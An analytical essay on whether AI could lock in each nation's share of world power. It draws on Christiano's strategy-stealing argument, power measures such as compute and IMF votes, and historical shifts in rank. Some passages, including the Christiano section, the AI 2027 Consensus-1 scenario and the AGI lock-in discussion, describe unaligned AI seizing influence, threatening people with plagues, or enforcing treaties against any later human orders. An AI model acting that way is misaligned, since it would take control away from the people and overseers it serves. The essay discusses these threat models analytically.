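# Preserving national shares of power through AI, and the hierarchy among states

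## How AI could keep each nation's share of power the same

Share-preserving AI is artificial intelligence that, by design or by agreement, keeps each party's share of total influence at its present level. The idea comes from research on AI safety, where the parties are usually humanity and AI systems with goals of their own. It is a hopeful idea in that setting because if people hold nearly all the world's resources when very capable AI arrives, and their share stays steady, they will still hold nearly everything afterwards.

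A national share is a country's fraction of the world total of some measure of power, such as economic output, computing power or votes in an international body. A freeze would keep every national share about where it is now, however much the total grew. A freeze that has become very hard to undo is a form of lock-in. The United States and China, which host the developers of the most capable AI models, would remain far ahead of most of the world, and a country near the bottom would stay there however rich it became.

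This outcome can occur without anyone intending it. Under certain conditions, it follows from an argument about humans and machines that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2019.

### Christiano's argument

Aligned AI does what the person or body it serves wants, even if those wants are bad, so an AI that faithfully serves a dictator counts as aligned. An unaligned AI pursues some other goal, and the stock example is a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Flexible influence means resources and power that their holder can later use for whatever goals they choose. Money is flexible in this way, unlike a machine that can only bend wire. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the very long run, so they would like their AI to gather resources and power now and let them decide later how to use them.

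Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world in which an unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. A small, single-minded competitor could perhaps outgrow a large, distracted one, leaving less than 99% of the universe's resources to serve human purposes. Christiano answers that humans can copy the AI's strategy. Whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. This is the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, if the unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same kind of trades and earn the money for humans.

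The step from copying to 99% comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, and it runs as follows.

1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the world's resources, so that each group is the same size as the unaligned AI.
2. Let every group follow the AI's own strategy, and be as good at it as the AI is.
3. There are now 100 contestants of equal size, all playing the same way. If the outcome depends only on what contestants do and never on who they are, none of them can expect more than any other.
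4. The shares add up to 100%, so each contestant expects 1%, and the 99 human groups together expect 99%.

Taylor proves this for what she calls a unit-sum game. Each of *n* players chooses an action, and the players then receive shares of a fixed total of 1. The shares depend on the actions and on some unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if swapping the players, along with their actions, only swaps their shares. In a symmetric game, suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, and knows the policy of the remaining players, the opposition. The coalition can then secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. It does this by splitting into *k* − 1 blocks, each as large as the opposition, and having each block independently draw its actions from the opposition's policy.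 The opposition is then one of *k* equal contestants and can expect at most 1/*k* of the total. The case of the 99 groups is the one where *k* = 100.

The blocks need no more coordination than the opposition has within its own ranks. This is a strength of the proof, because a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a plan that relied on the large group's secrets would be fragile. A weakness, which Taylor herself points out, is that real strategies depend on a group's circumstances. "Mine the ore under your feet" is useless advice to a group with no ore. A group therefore has to copy a general way of turning its own circumstances into resources, and she finds it unclear how to infer this from a rival's behaviour.

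### How copying can fail

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers alignment the most important, because people who can build clever AI but cannot make it serve them cannot benefit from its strategies. Several other failures come from human weaknesses. People need food and a working biosphere, so an AI can threaten them with an engineered plague, and they cannot make a matching threat. Someone can also change what an aligned AI works for by changing its owner's mind, and some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Values also drift from one generation to the next, and institutions can begin to pursue their own ends.

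In a conflict, a minority with 1% of the power might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, and the majority cannot copy that threat. Reckless players can also take risks that careful ones refuse. Players whose goals are easy to write down may find it easier to form an efficient coalition against others who cannot organise. Humans also care about things other than the distant future. If the AI invests everything it has and humans invest a tenth, the AI's 1% could become something like 10%. He sets aside the last item on the list, that our civilisation may matter partly through simulations of it, as strange and probably minor.

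Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, raised another objection in the comments under the essay, arguing that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes should do worse than one with no owner, and that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the owner would give a broad instruction, roughly to acquire influence that the owner can use later, and the AI would judge for itself which resources were worth having. This answers the objection about competence, but it requires the owner to trust a machine whose plans the owner may be unable to follow, which is a lot to ask of a person and even more of a government.

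### From humanity to nations

Suppose every nation has its own aligned AI. When the strongest nation's AI does something to gain influence, every other nation's AI does the same on the scale its resources allow. If the world's power is divided into 500 equal blocks of 0.2%, a small country might hold one block and a great power 100. If the AIs use the same strategy for every block, each block's expected final share is one five-hundredth of the total, so the small country can expect to keep its 0.2% and the great power its 20%.

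This step extends Christiano's argument, which was about humans holding their own against unaligned AI. His essay does not forecast how countries would fare against one another.

The extension is also much weaker than the original. In Christiano's example humanity is the 99%, and the argument works only for the larger side. A country with 0.2% of world power is in the paperclip machine's position. Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies but that a minority cannot always copy a majority's, for instance when the strategy is to favour people who share one's values. Taylor proves that a minority can do very badly even under symmetric rules. In her example every player names a number, and those who named the most popular number split the prize. With 1,000 players and numbers from 1 to 100, if 501 players secretly agree on a number at random, each of the other 499 has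 a one in a hundred chance of matching it. Together they can expect less than 1% of the prize, although they are almost half the players.

So equal AI would not by itself protect small countries from a bloc of large ones. Christiano adds that a majority does not need to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something it dislikes. He means this as reassurance, but for a small state it is closer to a danger, since that state could be in the minority.

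Taylor's result is also limited because it concerns expected shares of power. A country with a 1 in 500 chance of ruling the world, and otherwise left with nothing, has an expected share of 0.2%, the same as a country certain to keep 0.2%. A fair race with one outright winner would therefore preserve every nation's expected share, even though every nation but the winner would lose its actual share.

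Leaving aside blocs and outright winners, the extension still requires three things. The first is equally capable AI for every nation, since a country cannot copy a strategy that its AI is too weak to carry out. This is hard to achieve when a few countries hold most of the world's advanced chips.

The AI must also be loyal to the nation that uses it, and a country that rents its AI from abroad cannot take this for granted. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, describes a world in which one country becomes the dominant exporter of AI models. He expects that country to cut off supply rarely, if at all, and to gain leverage by subtly managing the flow of intelligence, much as major oil suppliers have managed the flow of oil. A customer country might have excellent AI and still gradually lose some of its share of power to the supplier. Loyalty to "the nation" is also ambiguous,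 because an AI that answers to a president preserves the president's power, which may not be the same as the country's.

Finally, there must be no advantage that grows with a country's size, because even small differences in growth rates can undo a freeze. If the world economy grows by 10% a year and a small country grows by 9% because it lacks scale, the small country's share roughly halves in about 72 years, the time it takes the world economy to grow a thousandfold. Space could produce much larger differences. The essay *How to make the future better* raises the possibility that a country with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system. This might give it a billion times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight, enough to outgrow all other countries without using force against them. Rivals could not copy the strategy once the resources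 were taken.

### Balance or treaty

AI could keep each nation's share of power the same in two ways. Many national AIs might each block the others' attempts to increase their share. Or states might agree on their shares and have AI enforce the agreement.

A balance needs no negotiation, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI developments could rupture the balance of power and raise the odds of a great-power war. Whether a balance lasts depends largely on whether attack is cheaper than defence. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, a contribution to an online debate, argues that if very advanced AI can devise cheap weapons that threaten everyone, each additional country with its own such AI endangers all the rest. On that view, the only remedy is a central authority with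 a decisive advantage over everybody else, which would end the balance. History gives a milder reason for doubt. A reader commenting on *Multilateral lock in*, an essay on whether competition between several powers could become permanent, observed that European states fought one another for centuries and that most of them now cooperate inside the European Union. The reader could see how a global autocracy might make itself permanent, through surveillance and tight control over who inherits power, but found it much harder to see what would make a rivalry permanent.

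AI could make a treaty far more durable, because an AI enforcer need not tire, die or change sides. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years, describes a superhuman AI in the United States and another in China jointly designing a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding task is to enforce a treaty, whatever orders anyone gives it later. In a reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, Consensus-1 would hold one party to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, leave the rest to human markets, and send robotic police after violators. The parties there are AI systems, but states could write the same clause. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* includes institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do) among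 the events that are fairly likely in our lifetimes and could have effects lasting an extremely long time.

The timing of a treaty affects whom it protects. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) objects to the usual advice to put off momentous decisions until people understand more, because some bargains are available only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. Two leading powers that each fear losing the race could both gain from a promise that the winner will leave the loser its share, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to make that promise. A country with no prospect of winning can't offer that promise in return, so an early bargain might well secure only the two leaders' shares.

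A treaty also requires somebody to choose each nation's percentage, which a balance of power does not. Present shares are an obvious starting point for negotiators, but the same system could enforce equal shares or shares that change over time.

### A country with 0.2%

If we count today's world power as 100,000 units, a country with a 0.2% share has 200 units and a leading power with a quarter of the total has 25,000. If the total grows a thousandfold to 100 million and both shares stay the same, the country will have 200,000 units and the leading power will have 25 million.

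The country now has twice as much as the whole world has today. If the units measure wealth, its people could be richer than any in history. But the leading power is still 125 times as strong, and the gap between them has grown from 24,800 units to 24.8 million. The country is exactly as weak as before in a war, in a vote weighted by economic size, or in an auction for something whose supply does not grow with the economy, such as land. It has also lost the chance to move up the hierarchy by growing faster than the leader for a few decades.

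## Ways to measure a nation's share of power

A share of world power has to be a share of something specific. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, about 3% of its economic output at market prices, and no permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. A promise to preserve India's share of power could refer to any of these, so its meaning is unclear until someone chooses a measure.

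### Output and population

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. To compare countries, economists convert their GDPs into a common currency. Output at market prices uses ordinary exchange rates. Output at purchasing-power parity (PPP) uses the rates at which the same basket of goods would cost the same everywhere, as Outlook Business' *India to surpass China in share of global GDP by 2060* explains. A haircut costs far less in Delhi than in New York, so India's output looks smaller at market prices than at PPP.

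Whether the United States or China ranks first depends on whether GDP is measured at market prices or at purchasing power parity (PPP). Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026), which uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for 2026, puts the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China at market prices and $11.7 trillion behind it at PPP. Market prices are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as oil or advanced chips, while PPP is better for what it can pay for at home, such as soldiers' wages.

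Market-price shares also move for reasons that have little to do with production. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects real growth of 6.5% for India in 2026 and 0.8% for Britain. But in the dollar figures that Outlook Business reports, both countries' output rises by about 6%, because inflation and exchange rates make up the difference. Under a freeze written in dollars, the relative size of the two economies would seem not to have changed.

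Population is the simplest measure, and it counts rich and poor people equally. It can also move in the opposite direction from other measures. If sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's people doubled while its share of output stayed fixed, its average income relative to the world's would halve.

### Military and industrial capability

Political scientists have long used the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project. It averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. By this measure, China had about 22% of world capability in 2012 and the United States about 14%. Because the six shares have equal weight, a country with many people and many steel mills scores well. The index does not count computer chips.

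The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that such totals overstate the power of populous countries, because a large population consumes resources as well as producing them, and the resources left over are what matter in a contest. As a rough substitute, he multiplies GDP by GDP per person. By this measure, the United States is almost ten times as powerful as China on 2026 figures at market prices. China is therefore well ahead on one respectable measure and far behind on another, and a negotiator could defend either.

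### Formal votes

Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote out of 193, whether it has ten thousand people or more than a billion. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a permanent seat and a veto on the Council.

A country's votes in the IMF depend mostly on its quota, which also sets the most it must pay in and how much it can borrow, as the IMF explains. Members split 5.502% of all votes equally, as basic votes, and each gets one more vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. The basic votes slightly raise the voting share of small countries and lower that of countries with large quotas. India, for example, has 2.75% of quotas, according to Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99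 billion SDRs*, but about 2.6% of votes.

### Five places under eight measures

The output shares below use the IMF's 2026 world totals of $126.3 trillion at market prices and $222.8 trillion at PPP. For the United States and China, output figures come from Business Today's *Top 10 global economies in 2026* (2026), and vote shares come from the IMF's 2024 list. Figures for the European Union and sub-Saharan Africa are approximate, and sub-Saharan Africa means the IMF's group of 45 countries.

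| Share of the world total | United States | China | India | European Union | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at market prices, 2026 | 26% | 17% | 3% | 18% | 2% |
| Output at PPP, 2026 | 15% | 20% | 8–9% | 14% | 3% |
| Population, 2026 | 4% | 17% | 18% | 5% | 15% |
| Composite Index of National Capability, 2012 | 14% | 22% | 8% | no joint score | no joint score |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | part of the other 18% | under 5% (2025–26 estimate) | part of the other 18% |
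| General Assembly votes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 14% | 23% |
| Permanent Security Council seats | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | none | 1 of 5 (France) | none |
| IMF votes | 16.5% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 26% | 5% |

The choice of measure matters most for the United States, whose share of compute is about 140 times its share of UN General Assembly votes. China ranks high on population, manufacturing and output at purchasing power parity, but its share of IMF votes is little more than a third of its share of output at market prices. India has a very large share of the world's population but a small share of power by almost every other measure.

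The European Union has more votes in the IMF than the United States, but only if one adds up the votes of 27 governments that do not always vote together. Sub-Saharan Africa's 45 countries do not always vote together either. They hold nearly a quarter of the votes in the General Assembly but produce only about 2% of world output at market prices. Freezing each country's share of General Assembly votes would take nothing from the region, but freezing shares of output would keep it at 2% of production with 15% of the world's people.

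### Where the world's AI chips are

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, is the most lopsided measure in the table and the hardest to estimate. The newest estimate, in the 27 October 2026 update of *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, is based on customs records of where AI chips went. It puts 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records are useful because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same news report puts the United States' share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, so China's lower share of compute reflects weaker chips as well as fewer of them.

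An older method adds up the performance of known clusters, which are large groups of chips working together. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* used this method to estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the total in May 2025 and China had 15%. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note from the bank that draws on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, puts the European Union under 5%. China's lower share under the newer method, 10%, does not necessarily mean that it lost ground, since the two methods count different things. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that the cluster figures for China are lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

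Smuggling also makes China's share of compute harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If China's other chips are held constant, its share of that total would be about 9% at the low smuggling estimate and about 17% at the high one. A treaty that froze compute shares would first have to settle China's share, which is uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

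All these figures measure where chips are, not who owns them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to 72% only by coincidence, since these five American companies own chips abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. Owners also don't always use their chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they train and run them on, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers anywhere can reach many AI supercomputers through the cloud.

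If a data centre in Malaysia belonged to an American company and ran a Chinese model on Taiwanese chips for customers in Indonesia, a count by location would credit Malaysia, a count by ownership would credit the United States, and a count by use would credit Indonesia. Such mixtures exist, and Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread.

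Each government in the example has a different kind of control over the machines. Malaysia can cut off the electricity. The United States can order the company to drop a customer or block it from exporting more chips. Taiwan has almost no share of compute by location, but it could interrupt the supply of replacements because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. China may have the least control if anyone can download the model, because it cannot take back a copy.

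Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, mapped 137 elements of the AI supply chain and found that ownership and location can diverge widely. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government is in control.

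### Consumption and control

A country's share of consumption is the fraction of the world's goods and services that its people use. Its share of control is the fraction of the world's resources whose use it can decide. Suppose a rich country pays every citizen of a poor one a generous income, and can stop at any time. The poor country's share of consumption rises, but its share of control hardly changes, and may even fall if its government becomes afraid to offend the rich country. Cheap AI services from a foreign supplier would have the same effect.

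Consumption and control can also diverge within a country, because a country that invests more of its output consumes less now and has more to direct later. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), by the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, puts China's share of world investment at almost 30%, up from 6.4% in 1992. China's share of world output at PPP is about 20%, so its share of consumption must be below 20%. Freezing shares of consumption would not protect flexible influence, the form of control that Christiano's argument seeks to protect.

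Voting shares are a closer measure of control, but not an exact one. The most important IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone with its 16.5%. A drop of less than two percentage points, to 14.9%, would end that veto. China could double its 6.1% share and still not have a veto.

### Ratios, ranks and gaps

Once states settle on a measure, they still have to decide which feature of it to hold constant. They could fix ratios, so that a country with twice another's output always has twice as much. Fixing every ratio is the same as fixing every share. They could instead fix only the rank order, or the absolute gaps between countries.

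The IMF's April 2026 forecasts, reported in NewsX's *Can India Become the World's Third Largest Economy by 2031*, show that rank, ratio and absolute gap can change differently within five years. American output rises from $32.4 trillion in 2026 to $39.0 trillion in 2031, and Chinese output from $20.8 trillion to $27.5 trillion. Their order doesn't change and the gap stays at about $11.5 trillion, but the ratio falls from 1.55 to 1.42. India's output rises from $4.2 trillion to $6.8 trillion, which moves it from sixth place to third. The American economy goes from 7.8 times the size of India's to 5.7 times, but the gap between them grows from $28 trillion to $32 trillion. An Indian minister could therefore cite rank and ratio to say truthfully that India is catching up, while an American official could cite the absolute gap to say truthfully that the United States is pulling away.

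Suppose a freeze had fixed every country's share of world output at its 2026 level, and world output still grew as forecast. In 2031 India's output would be $5.2 trillion, almost a quarter below its forecast, and that of the United States would be $40.6 trillion, $1.6 trillion above its forecast. The gap between the United States and China would widen to $14.5 trillion.

The choice matters even more over longer periods. If the combined output of the United States and China grew a thousandfold and the gap stayed at $11.5 trillion, the American lead would be only about 0.04% of either economy. Fixing gaps therefore makes countries practically equal if their economies grow enough, which makes the rule unattractive to whoever is ahead. Fixing ranks guarantees very little, since China could fall from about two-thirds of American output to a hundredth and remain second, provided that every country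 below it fell further.

### Why states would dispute the measure

Governments already favour the measures that suit them. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that his country would command about 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). Two months earlier, the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM) had argued for measuring the world economy at purchasing power parity (PPP), which more than doubles India's share. There are sound economic reasons to use PPP, and Bessent's forecast may well prove right, but neither government would probably accept the other's measure as the basis for a permanent settlement. African states would have good reason to prefer one vote per country to either measure.

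The IMF has tried to settle a dispute of this kind with a formula that calculates quotas from a country's GDP, openness to trade, economic variability and international reserves. The GDP measure is a compromise, weighted 60% at market prices and 40% at PPP. On 2026 figures, that blend would give China about 18%, roughly three times its present share of votes, and India about 5%, roughly twice its present share. Openness helps European countries, which trade heavily with their neighbours.

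Governments can still dispute their shares after adopting a formula, because they decide whether to apply its results. In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) describe American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role. They expect members to regard the quota review due in 2028 as illegitimate if it changes neither the formula nor the vote shares.

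States would also quarrel over the starting date. A freeze in 2026 would hold India at 3.3% of world output at market prices and Japan at 3.5%. On the IMF's forecasts, India's share would rise to 4.3% by 2031 and Japan's would fall to 3.2%, so India has a reason to delay the freeze and Japan has a reason to hurry it.

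## How states have changed rank, and what could stop them doing so

A ranking can last a long time without being locked in. Measured by output at purchasing power parity, the United States had the world's largest economy from before 1913 until China passed it in the 2010s. But nobody in 1950 had good grounds for thinking that no rival would ever catch up.

Lock-in depends on how likely change is, rather than on how long things stay the same. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) says that an event locks in a feature of the long-run future if people could not have predicted the feature before the event but a well-informed observer largely could afterwards. This hypothetical observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows what usually happens next. By this test, national shares of power are locked in once the observer would think any large change very unlikely,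 whatever poor countries do to bring one about. Over the past two centuries, national shares have changed greatly.

### Two centuries of movement

The shares of output below for 1820 to 2001 are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, from *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). The last column uses IMF estimates with newer prices, so small differences between 2001 and 2026 mean little.

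| Share of world output at PPP | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.9% | 17.1% | 8.8% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 12.3% | 20% |
| India | 16.0% | 12.1% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 8–9% |
| Britain | 5.2% | 9.0% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2% |
| United States | 1.8% | 8.8% | 18.9% | 27.3% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 15% |

China's share of world output fell from a third to less than a twentieth in 130 years, then regained more than half of that loss. The American share grew fifteenfold and has since fallen by almost half. Part of the decline in India's share between 1913 and 1950 is due only to a change of borders, because the earlier figures include what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh.

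The oldest figures are rough. Maddison gives China an income of exactly $600 per person in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, so its share in 1820 mostly reflects an estimate of its population. China's figure for 1950 is probably too low. Official growth rates, traced backwards from recent output, imply that the average Chinese person in the early 1950s lived on much less than it takes to survive. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), which extends Maddison's work to 2022, therefore uses slower growth for China, which gives a higher starting point. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* reproduces the explanation for this change.

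Suppose a treaty in 1950 had frozen every country's share of world output at Maddison's figure. China, which then had 22% of the world's people, would have kept 4.5%. In 2026 that would come to about $10 trillion at PPP, or $7,000 per person. China actually produces about $44 trillion, or $31,000 per person. The treaty figures are surely too high, because world output would have been smaller if China had grown so much less.

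Chinese people would still have grown richer under the treaty. World output grew sevenfold between 1950 and 2001, so even with a fixed share, China's income per person would have tripled, from $439 to about $1,300 in 1990 prices. It actually reached $3,583. A Chinese official defending the treaty in 2001 could have pointed to the fastest rise in living standards in the country's history, and few people would have known how much richer they could have been without it.

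A freeze in 1820, by contrast, would have held the United States, now the leading AI power, to less than 2% of world output.

### Whether poor countries have been catching up

China's rise does not show that poor countries in general gain on rich ones, though economists long expected them to. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model predicted that poorer countries would grow faster, with capital flowing to them from rich countries (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian 2026, *We Were Wrong About Convergence*). Nobody could test this rigorously until three decades later, when comparable data for many countries became available.

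Early tests found little sign that poor countries were catching up with rich ones. In 2021 the economists Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You reported that poor countries had, on average, begun to catch up around 2000, but were closing less than 1% of the gap each year. At that pace, halving the gap would take at least 70 years. Even this progress may have been temporary. In January 2025 Indermit Gill, then the World Bank's chief economist, wrote that since 2014 income per person in developing countries other than China and India had grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than in rich countries.

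The answer also depends on whether one counts people or countries. In 1950 China and India had more than a third of the world's people and were poorer than the African average. On Maddison's figures, the average American had 22 times the income of the average Chinese person in 1950 and 8 times in 2001. The ratio for India fell only from 15 to 14, and for Africa it rose from 11 to 19. So for much of Africa, an end to catch-up growth would remove the prospect of catching up more than it would interrupt an established trend.

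### Catch-up growth when machines do the work

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell makes the most direct argument that AI would end catch-up growth. He says that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, a stronger claim than Maddison's figures for Africa support. But his explanation of how catch-up works where it happens is standard economics.

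Production today needs both labour and capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive assets besides labour. Extra capital adds less when there are too few people to use it, since a worker gains little from a third hammer. Poor countries have many workers and few machines, so an imported machine adds a lot to their output. They can also import know-how. Rich countries already have the machines and can keep growing only by inventing better ones.

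A textbook formula shows how large the advantage could be. Output is *Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent of one-third means a third of income goes to the owners of capital, and Trammell puts the historical range in rich countries at 20% to 40%. If a rich country has $200,000 of capital per person and a poor one with the same technology has $10,000, an extra dollar of capital produces about seven times as much in the poor country (20^(2/3) ≈ 7.4). In practice, bad roads, weak courts and poor schooling remove much of this advantage, which helps to explain why so many countries have not caught up.

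Full automation removes the advantage. Trammell uses the term to mean that capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. The formula becomes *Y* = *A* × *K*, and an extra dollar of capital produces the same amount in both countries. If both invest a fraction *s* of their output and lose a fraction *d* of their capital to wear each year, both grow at the rate *sA* − *d*. When capital has grown a thousandfold, the rich country has $200 million per person and the poor one $10 million, so the ratio is still 20 to 1.

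Trammell therefore concludes that countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. He credits the underlying point to the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who observed in 2021 that catch-up growth of this kind ends when capital can substitute well for labour. Nobody would have to negotiate or enforce these fixed relative incomes, though the gaps would widen if rich countries saved more or earned higher returns.

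Countries with the right natural resources might still gain ground. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. But Trammell estimates that only about 5% of world income goes to the owners of natural resources, leaving aside urban land. Even if the poorest countries owned all these resources, their share of world income would probably take a long time to pass 5%, if it ever did. They do not own them all, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. Still, 5% would be more than twice sub-Saharan Africa's present share of world output at market prices. The limit might disappear in the very distant future, once solar panels and robot factories had filled the available land. Land would then be the scarce input, and a country's rank might depend on its area.

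The conclusion also assumes that countries save the same share of their income, and saving would matter more in an automated economy than it does now. Suppose capital earns 20% a year after depreciation. A country that reinvests 40% of this income grows by 8% a year, and one that reinvests 20% grows by 4%. The first country doubles its size relative to the second about every 18 years and closes a twentyfold gap in about 80. Diminishing returns limit this strategy today but would not under full automation. Poor countries find it hard to save because their people need the money now, but a government whose citizens could live well on a small part of national income might be able to save more.

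Starting capital is also only a rough guide, because some kinds of capital will be far more useful than others. Trammell points out that a cheap house plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. A country with most of its wealth in housing would start further behind than its capital per person suggests, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would start further ahead.

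Shares of output could move quickly even if shares of income did not, because robot factories that need no skilled workers can go almost anywhere. In Trammell's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year. A small country could rise quickly in the output rankings this way and gain some control over the machines on its territory, but most of the income would belong to foreigners.

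### Population, technology, war and misrule

Countries have changed rank through population growth as well as catch-up growth. Before industrialisation, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*, the size of an economy depended directly on the number of people in it. Population still mattered long afterwards. Between 1820 and 1950, the American share of the world's people rose about sixfold, from 1% to 6%, while American income relative to the world average rose by a factor of 2.4. Immigration and births therefore did more than rising productivity to make the United States the largest economy.

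Under full automation, a growing population would no longer raise output much, because a country could build artificial workers faster than it could bring up children. Africa's share of world population could keep rising without affecting its share of world output. Trammell allows for an exception if governments managed to cap inequality permanently, guaranteeing everyone a reasonable fraction of world income. The groups with the highest birth rates would then gain the most.

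Technology once spread because those who had it could not easily keep it to themselves. In 1870 Britain produced 9% of world output with 2.5% of the world's people. Other countries then built their own railways and steelworks, and by 1907–09 American output per person was 26% above Britain's, according to an estimate reproduced by Our World in Data. AI could spread much faster than steelmaking, since anyone can copy a downloadable model in hours. But it could also spread less, because a company can sell access to a model over the internet without releasing the model itself, and its customers may learn very little about how to build one. Even a country with a copy of the best model could lack the chips to run it on a large scale.

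War has changed states' shares of power abruptly. Between 1913 and 1950, a period with two world wars and a depression, Germany's share of world output fell from 8.7% to 5.0% and the American share rose from 18.9% to 27.3%. *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention among the main reasons governments have failed to last, citing Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after 12 years. If one state or alliance used AI to gain overwhelming military superiority, wars between states might cease, which would remove one of the oldest causes of changes in rank. Before that, AI could make upheavals more frequent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AI sped up technological and social change in proportion to its speed of thought, people would see a lot of turmoil within a single year. They think rulers would therefore have a reason to invest in stability early, if only to stay alive and in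 power.

Powerful states have also lost rank through their own decisions. The Soviet Union produced 9.4% of world output in 1973, and the same territory produced 3.6% in 2001. China's share was still only about 5% in 1976, at the end of the Cultural Revolution, according to Wong in the *South China Morning Post*. It began its long rise after Mao Zedong died that year. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that ageing matters less than Caplan's view implies, because it found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

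AI might give rulers better advice and so prevent some disasters. A worse possibility is that misrule would no longer lower a country's rank. Bad government ruins an economy partly because frightened, hungry or badly educated people work poorly, and this would matter much less if machines did the work. A ruler with a loyal robot army would also have less to fear from a revolt. The country could then stay near the top for a very long time, no matter how its people lived.

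### How an agreement could be made to last

Even with these changes, states might still change rank to some extent. An agreement to fix national shares of power would be meant to prevent this. Past agreements have not lasted because the people who made them died, changed their minds or lost the power to enforce them. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove each of these weaknesses. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its purpose for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

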